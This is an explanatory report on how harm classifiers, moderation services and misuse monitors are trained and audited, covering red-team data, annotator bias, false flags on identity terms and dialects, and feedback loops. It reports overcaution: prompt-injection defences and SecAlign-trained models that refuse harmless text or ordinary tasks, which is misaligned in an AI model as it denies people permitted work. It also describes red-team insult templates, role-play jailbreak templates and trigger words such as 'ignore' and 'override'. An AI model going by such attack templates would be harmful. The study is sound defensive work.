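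Anthropic paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y, and changed only X and Y. If X is a religion or nationality, each use of the template adds another harmful example containing that group's name.

The workers also favored certain topics in their attacks. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, and the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism and self-harm were among the rarer tags. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks in which workers asked for code, although the models had learned some Python. The training data for a classifier built only on this collection would therefore include many insults but no requests for malware.

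*STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, notes that very few red-teaming reports describe who took part. In the earlier studies it cites, most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and most red-teaming covers only attacks in English. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, treats who should take part as an open question.

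Workers who don't speak a dialect will seldom write attacks in it. This alone would lower the dialect's likelihood ratio, making the classifier more likely to miss harm in that dialect. A narrow workforce can also lead to more false alarms for the people it leaves out, if the workers imitate the dialect in their attacks or if the developer has even fewer harmless examples of it.

### Public collections

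Many developers start from examples that others have published. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. Its online catalogue had grown to 149 by April 2025. These counts are now out of date, but developers still use many of these datasets.

Of the 144 datasets, 113 were only in English. Very few contained natural conversations between users and chatbots. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, so their harmful examples are often a researcher's idea of what a criminal would type. Röttger and colleagues also found that reuse was increasing. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets took material from older ones, and in 2024, 34 of 59 did.

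A single collection can supply a large share of a dataset's examples. The example of banknotes and stage money comes from a general-harm dataset that Wu and Wei built in 2026, starting with requests from public red-team collections. In the first of their three pools, 13 collections supplied 69,454 requests, and 48,429 of these, or about 70%, came from WildJailbreak. The other pools brought in more collections, and WildJailbreak accounts for 27% of the pairs in the finished dataset.

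| Origin of the request | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 140,406 | 27% |
| ALERT (two versions) | 103,150 | 20% |
| Anthropic's 2022 red-team attacks (two draws) | 80,384 | 15% |
| SALAD-Bench (two versions) | 52,913 | 10% |
| 24 other sources | 97,592 | 19% |
| No match in the three pools | 48,226 | 9% |

Even these shares may overstate the variety. Röttger and colleagues cite ALERT as an example of a dataset that samples older material and extends it with templates. The 15% from Anthropic's attacks comes from a collection written mostly by about 50 people.

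Reuse can also change what a label means. For their first pool, Wu and Wei took the opening message from each Anthropic attack they used. But many of those conversations had several turns, and the workers rated only about 35% of their own attacks as successful, so some opening messages may have been innocent questions that led up to something worse. A developer who labelled every opening message harmful would then teach a classifier to flag some innocent questions. Wu and Wei reduced this risk by having a language model rewrite each request and write a matching harmless version.

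Their records are unusually detailed, but they no longer have the scripts that gathered requests from 17 of their 31 sources. An auditor could read the saved requests from those sources but could not fully reconstruct what the scripts left out.

Public collections of jailbreaks contain a lot of role-play. Wu and Wei took 257 jailbreak templates from two such collections. Three of the twelve they used most often cast the model as a shy girl who loves reading, a machine that helps new writers, and a makeup artist. Someone writing fiction with a chatbot might start a conversation in much the same way.

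Wu and Wei placed each template around both a harmful request and its harmless counterpart, so the template doesn't help predict the label. If a developer uses such templates only in harmful examples, the classifier will treat role-play as strong evidence of harm, and people who write stories will get more of the false alarms.

### Requests written by language models

Language models can supply examples on topics that human writers neglected. Röttger and colleagues found that models had written every prompt in 21 of the 102 datasets published since the start of 2023, and the model used was most often some version of GPT-3.5. But model-written examples can share patterns particular to the model that wrote them, and those patterns can recur hundreds of thousands of times.

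Wu and Wei tried to prevent this while Claude, Anthropic's language model, was writing their pairs. Every minute, a program recounted the words that kept appearing on only one side of the pairs, so that later pairs could use them on the other side. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. "Own" had the opposite imbalance, appearing only in the harmless request in 14,815 more pairs. Later edits cut these differences to 7,377 and 5,988. Both are small shares of about 520,000 pairs, but neither word has much to do with danger, and a developer who didn't count words would probably not have noticed the imbalances.

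Wu and Wei's screening rules may have introduced another imbalance. They rejected any pair whose harmful request contained a word such as "hack", "illegal" or "scam", or whose harmless request contained a word such as "quietly" or "undetected". If they applied these rules to the whole dataset, "hack" can appear only in harmless requests and "quietly" only in harmful ones. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat "quietly" as a sign of harm and flag a parent's question about how to leave a nursery quietly.

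For each pair in this dataset, Claude followed instructions to write one harmful request and one harmless one, and those instructions determined the labels. A second model judged every request separately and flagged the label as doubtful in about 5% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs, so roughly 27,000 pairs in the dataset have a label that another model would flag.

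### Official lists

Sometimes a government or an international body decides which examples enter a set. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It runs a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that its members use to recognise known terrorist images and videos. Members originally limited the database to material linked to organisations on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list, where the terrorist organisations are mostly al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their affiliates. GIFCT later widened the scope to include footage of the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch and, from 2021, attackers' manifestos.

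A hash matches only copies or near copies of a known file, so this kind of imbalance mostly causes missed harm, such as far-right propaganda that isn't on any list. False alarms become a risk if a developer trains a text classifier on the listed material. Islamist propaganda uses religious phrases that millions of Muslims use every day, and a classifier trained on few harmless examples of those phrases would treat them as signs of terrorism.

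### How annotators' beliefs affect labels

People still label much of the data, and they often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had three reviewers judge how successful each of 1,000 red-team attacks had been. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and they were unsure whether the people judging an answer about making methamphetamine knew enough chemistry to do so.

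Annotators disagree partly because they hold different beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in which Americans rated how offensive and how racist social-media posts were. The first study had 641 participants and 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, used by many Black Americans. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs. The table gives correlations between these answers and the ratings. A dash means the study reported no significant correlation.

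| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Posts with swear words rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significance) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

Annotators with more racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist, and slightly more likely to call harmless posts in African American English racist. The first correlation (−0.57) accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings, and the second (0.09) for less than 1%. In this study, annotators' beliefs mattered far more for missed harm than for false alarms about dialect.

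The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. Its 173 participants rated 571 posts, some of which combined AAE or anti-Black content with vulgar words. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE posts in either study, which Sap and colleagues had not expected. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore do less to correct labels for AAE than developers hope.

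Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that rates how toxic a text is. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot study. The result suggests that a classifier can reflect some annotators' views more than others', but it does not show that the labels used to train Perspective caused the difference.

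Annotators in both studies gave their personal opinions, whereas many labelling projects give annotators a detailed definition of harm. A definition probably narrows the differences but doesn't remove them. Sap and colleagues note that other researchers have found bias against AAE in some datasets whose annotators had such a definition.

### Majority labels and disagreement

Most projects combine several annotators' ratings into a single label, by averaging or by majority vote, so the label depends on whom the developer hired. Suppose one group of annotators flags a certain kind of joke as harmful 70% of the time, another group flags it 20% of the time, and three randomly chosen annotators vote on each joke. If 80% of the annotators belong to the stricter group, the majority will label about 65% of the jokes harmful. If only 20% do, the figure falls to about 22%.

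Sap and colleagues recommend keeping the individual ratings and modelling how they vary with the annotators' identities and beliefs. Under a majority vote, a post that two of six annotators flag gets the same label as a post that nobody flags. If those two are the only annotators from the group that the post describes, they may have recognised an insult that the others missed. If they are the two who most dislike informal English and the post is in African American English, a harmful label would probably be a mistake. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know who flagged the post, which means collecting sensitive information about annotators.

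A classifier eventually has to flag a message or let it through, so somebody must settle the disagreement among raters. A developer who keeps the individual ratings can do this openly when setting the threshold, and can change the decision later. With majority labels, the disagreement was already settled when the raters were chosen.

Another objection is that some disagreement among labelers is only error. Workers paid by the task may rush, and six laypeople who disagree about whether a recipe produces a nerve agent are less useful than one chemist. The argument for keeping disagreement is strongest where the harm lies in how people understand a text, as with insults, and much weaker where the harm depends on a technical fact.

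Developers can also leave out disputed cases. For a dataset on policy violations, Wu and Wei used two collections in which several annotators had marked the rules each text broke. They labeled a rule as broken if most annotators had marked it, labeled it as unbroken if none had, and left it unlabeled if only a minority had. This gives cleaner labels, but the classifier isn't trained on the cases that people find hardest to judge.

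### When a monitor supplies its own examples

When investigators have read an account's history and banned it for misuse, as Anthropic's investigators do, the label is probably right. But if they read only accounts that a misuse monitor has flagged, the confirmed cases over-represent the kinds of misuse the monitor was already good at finding.

Suppose two groups of users send equal numbers of messages and each commits 100 violations. The monitor finds 60 in the first group and 30 in the second, and investigators confirm all 90. If the developer adds these cases to the next reference set, the first group will supply twice as many harmful examples as the second, even though harm is equally common in both. If the set also contains equal numbers of harmless messages from each group, the odds of harm will look twice as high for the first. A monitor retrained on this set could flag more harmless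 people in the first group, and the set would still contain none of the 70 violations missed in the second.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when a similar process repeats many times. In its model, a police force decides each day which of two areas to send an officer to by drawing a ball from an urn. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for crimes recorded in the other. The force puts the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, adds another of the same colour.

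When crime is equally common in both areas, the final share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting numbers. With 60 red and 30 black balls, the distribution is Beta(60, 30), which has a mean of two-thirds and a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The force has no tendency to move back towards an equal split. Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result worse. With rates of 10% and 11%, the force eventually sends the officer only to the area with 11%.

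Residents' reports weaken this loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland in which 56.7% of the patrols should have gone to the first. When the force learned only from crimes that officers discovered, the first area eventually got all the patrols. When reports counted as much as discoveries, the formula in their paper gives the first area about 60%. That figure assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and they often do not.

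The model is proof that such a loop can arise under its assumptions, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in any AI misuse monitor. A monitor can score every message, whereas an officer in the model sees only one area a day. For a monitor, the loop depends on which messages people review and then add to the reference set. If they review only flagged messages, they won't see the violations the monitor missed, just as police don't see crimes in areas they don't patrol. If they also read a random sample of the unflagged messages or receive outside reports, they can discover what the monitor is missing.

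GuardrailAgent, the jailbreak detector that saves attacks to its own store, is a partial example. It checks what the model wrote before adding an attack, which provides some evidence that does not depend on resemblance to stored attacks. A system that added prompts only because they resembled its existing examples would be much closer to the urn.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the force should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this correction, the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing system, fluctuated around the true rates in simulations. A similar correction for the misuse monitor would weight each confirmed case by the inverse of the detection rate in its group. Dividing 60 by 0.6 and 30 by 0.3 gives the true number of violations, 100 in each group.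 But the developer can estimate those detection rates only by looking for violations among messages that the monitor did not flag.

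## Words that classifiers mistake for harm, and harm without those words

The way developers collect examples can lead a classifier to treat an ordinary word as a sign of harm, and the best-documented case is the word "gay". Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation software, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled toxic or not toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

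The 0.5% includes toxic comments, so the gap in the word's frequency between toxic and harmless comments is even wider. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of the training comments were toxic, "gay" appeared in about 0.23% of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 13. More than half of the comments containing the word would then be toxic. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other terms.

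| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 13 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 9 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 6 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 3 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.6 |

The estimates for rare words are rough, since "heterosexual" must have appeared in only two or three toxic comments. Part of the imbalance for "gay" may reflect actual usage, because people do use the word as an insult. Even so, a classifier could learn to distinguish the insult from a man describing himself as gay. The networks that Dixon and colleagues used can take context into account, but the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for them to learn the difference.

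Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding to the training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the networks had learned this too. They trained a control version with 4,620 random article passages instead. They then ran every version on 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", in which only the identity term changed.

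With the targeted passages, the total difference between the terms' false-positive rates fell by 29%, whereas it rose by 5% with the random passages. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed (an AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960). A shortage of harmless examples was therefore one cause of the false flags, but about 70% of the difference between terms remained.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a follow-up from the same team, lists three possible origins of such imbalances: who uses a site, what the annotators believe, and how the developer picks comments to label. The experiment can't show which one was responsible, because extra harmless examples could help in all three cases.

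### False flags on texts about nine groups

Later audits looked for the same problem in commercial services. For *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2025), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues ran about 568,000 texts through five moderation systems: Jigsaw's Perspective API, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, the Llama Guard model, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Most of the texts were tweets and online comments that people had already labelled. The rest were OpenAI's moderation test data and plot summaries of films and television episodes, which the researchers counted as harmless if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or lower, or the television equivalent.

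The researchers tagged each text with the groups it was about, such as women, LGBT people or people of non-Christian religions. For systems that return a yes or no, they divided each group's false-positive rate by the rate for all harmless texts, so a value of 2 means that harmless texts about that group were wrongly flagged twice as often as harmless texts overall. For systems that return scores, they compared median scores in the same way.

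Every system wrongly flagged harmless text about at least one group more often than average, and these groups were not only minorities. Claude wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless plot summaries and OpenAI test texts, but nearly 25% of those about men. OpenAI's service flagged texts about men in this collection at five times its overall rate of about 3%. On the older comments, both Claude and Llama Guard wrongly flagged text about white people at a higher rate than text about any other group.

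The most consistent result was for non-Christian religions. Proebsting and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for a text's length, its type and the other groups it mentioned. The coefficients imply that a text about a non-Christian religion had about 3 times the usual odds of a false flag from OpenAI's service, 4 times from Claude and 5 times from Llama Guard. Google's service and Perspective also gave such texts higher scores. The flag categories often matched stereotypes. The systems tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, and texts about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, as sexual content.

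These comparisons can mislead if texts about some groups are harder to judge. For each system, the researchers read 50 comments that it had supposedly flagged or scored wrongly. In OpenAI's sample, 42 were about politics and 23 contained biased speech against a group. Some of the comments labeled harmless may therefore have been mislabeled and correctly flagged.

Template sentences avoid this problem, and Proebsting and colleagues reused the ones from Dixon and colleagues. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar sentences, and it flagged none of the harmless ones about men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians or disabled people. But it flagged harmless sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate for the templates. Perspective's median score for harmless LGBT sentences was also 3.6 times the overall median, years after Jigsaw's own researchers had described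 this bias. Perspective did better on real comments, where its highest ratio was 1.6.

The audit covered only harmless text, on the grounds that other researchers already focus on missed harm. It therefore cannot show whether a system with few false flags for a group also misses more abuse of that group.

### Services that miss implicit hate

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured both errors. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, using four collections in which half of the texts were hateful. The table compares two of these collections. HateXplain consists of short posts, often with explicit hate. ToxiGen contains mostly implicit hate, much of it written by a language model. One of its statements ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without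 using a slur or naming any group.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

All five services raised more false alarms on HateXplain than on ToxiGen, and missed more hate on ToxiGen. Classifiers that react to hateful vocabulary would likely produce this pattern, because harmless posts in HateXplain often contain that vocabulary and hateful statements in ToxiGen often lack it. The two datasets also have different labelling rules, so vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

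Classifiers miss some hateful statements because of where their threshold is set. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, yet its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them but also flagged more harmless statements. A better threshold would have helped Google's service much less, because its AUC on the same statements was 0.65.

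Hartmann and colleagues tested whether identity words themselves raised the scores by replacing minority terms in sentences with majority ones and comparing the scores. They used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Terms for women and Black people had small effects, and most services scored terms for Latin American people slightly lower than "white".

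When a classifier treats "gay" and "LGBTQ+" differently, the way people have used the words is probably a better explanation than hostility to the group, because both terms refer to much the same people. People often use "gay" as an insult and seldom use "LGBTQ+" that way, so "gay" appears far more often in collections of abuse. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with neutral words for minorities had the label "hate speech". The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it has the same imbalance.

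The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to the services' mistakes. For harmless ToxiGen statements that OpenAI's service flagged, the top five words included "gay", "muslim" and "christians". For hateful statements it missed, the top five included "lucky" and "health". Google's service also depended on identity words, which made up 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to its false flags. The method covers only texts that the services got wrong, so it can't be used to tell how often a harmless mention of Muslims is flagged.

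In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements, which made it at best slightly more accurate than flagging all 400.

Two of the researchers read 928 of the false flags and 1,086 of the missed texts. They judged that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the supposedly false flags were correct and 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed hate was harmless. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, but corrections of this size would not remove the pattern. The services may also have changed since 2024.

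### Harmless sentences and implicit hate in eleven languages

The results on reclaimed slurs discussed earlier came from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite. Each of its short sentences tests one skill, and many of the hateful ones have a harmless counterpart with the same alarming word. For example, it includes both the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you." A later version, Multilingual HateCheck, covers ten more languages, and native speakers wrote or checked the sentences.

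Sabadin and colleagues used both suites to test five open systems. The simplest was HurtLex, a list of offensive words. The others were a multilingual toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. For each language they had between 882 and 973 harmless contrast examples, including mentions of minorities, quotations of hate by people objecting to it, and friendly swearing. They ran the guard models on all of these examples in English and Arabic, and on at least 418 in each other language. They also had about 140 hateful statements per language that contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults.

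Each cell below gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, followed by the share of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 41% / 15% | 26% / 9% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Mandarin | 42% / 54% | 62% / 19% | 40% / 28% | 23% / 24% | 61% / 6% |
| German | 31% / 83% | 52% / 40% | 50% / 33% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
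| Polish | 14% / 85% | 41% / 46% | 44% / 42% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 43% / 50% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 23% / 72% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

In English, the word list missed much of the implicit hate and flagged many harmless sentences. Much of the implicit hate it caught contained "gay" or "black", and the same words caused many of its false flags. When the researchers restored some very common words they had removed from the list, the share of implicit hate it missed fell to 46%, but it flagged 70% of the harmless sentences. In Hindi it flagged nothing, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters. A company that published only false-positive rates could report a rate of zero for Hindi and present it as perfect treatment of Hindi speakers.

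PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard rank the English sentences almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.84. Their results look very different mostly because the models use different thresholds for calling a sentence unsafe. PolyGuard's threshold is low, so it misses almost no harmful sentences but flags many safe ones. Its 60.7% figure therefore reflects a cautious threshold as well as any confusion about words.

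The toxicity classifier's AUC in English was 0.52, so it gave hateful statements hardly higher scores than harmless ones, and no threshold would have separated the two well. In the same test, individual native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.99. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, and for yes-or-no judgements it is comparable to AUC. Across all languages, native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99, and the systems scored reliably lower than they did in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

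Larger guard models helped some languages much more than others. The average AUC across nine languages rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the larger one, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi stayed at 0.54. Users who write Hindi in Latin letters, as many do online, would gain almost nothing from the larger model.

These figures come from artificial sentences written to trip up classifiers, so they don't estimate how often false flags occur in ordinary conversation. A person who never quotes hate speech or uses a reclaimed slur would get far fewer false flags than the table suggests, while an activist who does so every day might get about as many.

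### The argument that both errors have one cause

Researchers usually treat false flags as a problem of fairness and missed harm as a problem of coverage. The view of Sabadin and colleagues that both come from judging a message by its form rests on five premises:

1. A system that judges by form gives a high score to any text that looks like known abuse, whatever the text does.
2. Much harmless speech looks like abuse, including reclaimed slurs, friendly swearing and quotations of hate.
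3. Such a system recognises harm only in forms that it has learned.
4. Much harm does not take those forms. An adult who grooms a child, for example, may use nothing but praise, small talk and requests for secrecy.
5. Existing systems judge largely by form.

Existing systems therefore wrongly flag harmless speech and miss real harm for the same reason, so a developer who reduces one error should check what happens to the other.

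The first three premises are hard to dispute, and they fit the earlier worked example, in which the classifier gave one feature too much weight and so ranked a harmless message above a harmful one.

The fourth premise is true, but some of the harm it describes arises instead because the classifier lacks information. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise. Even a perfect classifier would need to know who sent the message to tell these cases apart, and learning to rely less on vocabulary would not supply that information.

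Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise, which the eleven-language test supports in one respect. If both errors come from misjudging what a sentence does, a model that judges this better should make fewer of each. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed less implicit hate than the small one in all nine languages where its ranking clearly improved. Changing only the threshold would have reduced one error and increased the other, which is roughly what happened in Arabic.

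But a system can do worse than native speakers for reasons other than judging sentences by their wording. The three guard models were built to assess requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, whereas the test used single statements about social groups. A model that flags quoted hate speech may be applying a policy against repeating it. In romanised Hindi, the guard models could barely tell the two kinds of sentence apart, probably because they were unfamiliar with such text rather than because they relied too much on certain words.

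Some of the labels are also doubtful. French annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful. Systems did at least as well as native speakers in four cases, three of them in French, which the researchers attribute to the French speakers' low scores. PolyGuard flags 63% of the same sentences, which the labels count as errors, but many French speakers would agree with it.

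Sabadin and colleagues also claim that the two errors tend to fall on the same communities, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their main example is PolyGuard in Arabic, where it flagged more harmless sentences than in any other language and missed 16% of the implicit hate, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. The difference in missed hate is larger than chance would explain, but the difference in false flags is not. When the researchers shuffled the results between languages in a permutation test, false-flag gaps as large as PolyGuard's appeared about half the time. Arabic speakers clearly get less protection from PolyGuard, but it's uncertain whether they also get more false flags.

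They propose training and testing systems on what a message does, such as asking for secrecy or demanding payment. They have not tested this remedy, because the necessary test sets for grooming, coercion and scams do not exist yet. They also have a commercial interest in it. Sabadin and Harding founded and run Tuteliq, which develops this kind of detection, and Kingston, of the University of Lancashire, advises the company. They disclose this and tested none of the company's products. They also published their code and the systems' outputs, so others can check the measurements, but the remedy itself still needs independent evidence.

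### Trigger words in defences against prompt injection

Classifiers make the same mistake with words unrelated to social groups. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the system obey them. Defences trained on such attacks can learn to reject harmless text that contains words typical of the attacks, such as "ignore" or "override".

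*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five filters on 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of attacks. The researchers then removed those words from the 113 prompts and ran the filters again.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the words |
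|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words tests their effect better than comparing the 113 prompts with ordinary ones, which differ in other ways too. The words account for 30 of the 54 percentage points for ProtectAI v2 and nearly all of Prompt Guard 2's few false flags. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the prompts without the words, so something else about these prompts must have caused those flags. Deepset flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, and trigger words made almost no difference.

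Li and colleagues conclude that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure compares the 113 prompts with the ordinary ones. The removal test, which involves three words per prompt, gives a smaller effect of 1 to 30 percentage points, depending on the filter.

Some developers train the language model itself to resist injections instead of adding a filter. StruQ does this by separating instructions from data with special markers, and SecAlign by training the model to prefer safe answers. Of the 113 prompts with trigger words, Llama 3 refused 8 without either method, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. Mistral's refusals rose from 3 to 17 with StruQ but fell to none with SecAlign. Training against attacks therefore doesn't always make a model refuse more prompts that contain these words.

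*The Autonomy Tax* found much larger effects on 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none of them before training with StruQ or SecAlign, and between 25% and 71% afterwards. The paper lists a refusal rate of only 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, a version that Meta trained. One refusal among 61 texts would be 1.6%, so this figure probably comes from a different set of texts and isn't directly comparable.

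The words may not have caused all of these refusals. In another experiment in the same paper, the SecAlign versions of both models refused nearly half of the ordinary office, banking and travel tasks at the first step, before they had read any outside text. A model that refuses so much harmless work might have rejected many of the technical texts whatever words they contained. To measure the effect of "override", the researchers would have needed to test the same texts without it, as in the removal test by Li and colleagues.

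### Why a guard can pass XSTest and still flag harmless messages

Developers often check for this kind of error with XSTest. Its 250 safe prompts include questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), as well as figures of speech, definitions, historical events and questions about fictional characters. A low false-positive rate on these prompts is evidence that a guard does more than match words. The test also includes 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, so a guard can't do well overall by letting everything through.

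XSTest covers a narrow part of the problem, however. Its prompts are short questions in standard English, and most of the alarming words in them have an obviously innocent reading. It has no reclaimed slurs used among friends, no posts that quote abuse in order to object to it, no romanised Hindi and no software documentation with attack-like phrases. A classifier that has learned that "kill" is harmless before "a Python process" may still flag harmless uses of "queer". The test has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its prompts or close imitations.

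Its small size limits what it can show, especially about any one type of message. A guard that flags 5 of the 250 safe prompts has a false-positive rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 4.6%. In ordinary traffic, a guard at the top of that range would wrongly flag about five times as many safe messages as one at the bottom. With only about 25 safe prompts of each type, a guard could also fail badly on one type and still have a fairly low overall rate.

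Overall scores on larger tests give even less information about false flags. Islam and colleagues list several recent guards with F1 scores of about 89 on WildGuardMix, one of the public collections in their comparison. If half of a test set is harmful, a guard with that score could catch 89% of the harmful prompts and flag 11% of the harmless ones, and readers could not tell from the score which harmless prompts it flagged.

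A classifier's low false-positive rate on one collection may not hold on another. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective flagged only 3.3% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments, a collection that Jigsaw itself had published, but 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

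## Why some dialects are flagged more often

A classifier can react to a whole way of writing as well as to single words. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary, usually shared by people from the same region or social background. Most studies of this problem examine African American English (AAE), which has verb forms that standard American English lacks. For example, "I be tripping" describes something the speaker does habitually. AAE speakers online also often spell words as they pronounce them, such as "dat" for "that". A dialect shows in almost every message, so it is harder for a user to avoid than a single word.

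### How researchers identify a dialect in text

Tweets aren't labeled with their author's dialect, so researchers have to infer it. Most use a tool from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). Blodgett, Green and O'Connor took 59.2 million tweets with location data, posted by 2.8 million Americans in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial makeup of the surrounding census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people, and then averaged the results for each user.

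They then fitted a model with four lists of word frequencies, one each for the Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. The model treats every message as a mixture of the four lists. It first assumes that the mixture resembles the makeup of the places the author tweets from, and then adjusts it to fit the words. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore still count as white-aligned. The model measures how strongly a word belongs to the Black-aligned list with a ratio much like the likelihood ratio used earlier:

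ratio for a word = its frequency in the Black-aligned list ÷ its frequency in the other lists

The ratio is about 1,800 for "sholl" (sure) and 930 for "iont" (I don't). Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 such spellings from earlier research on AAE, and 30 had a ratio of at least 1. Users with strongly Black-aligned language used the habitual "be" in their tweets about 12 times as often as users with strongly white-aligned language.

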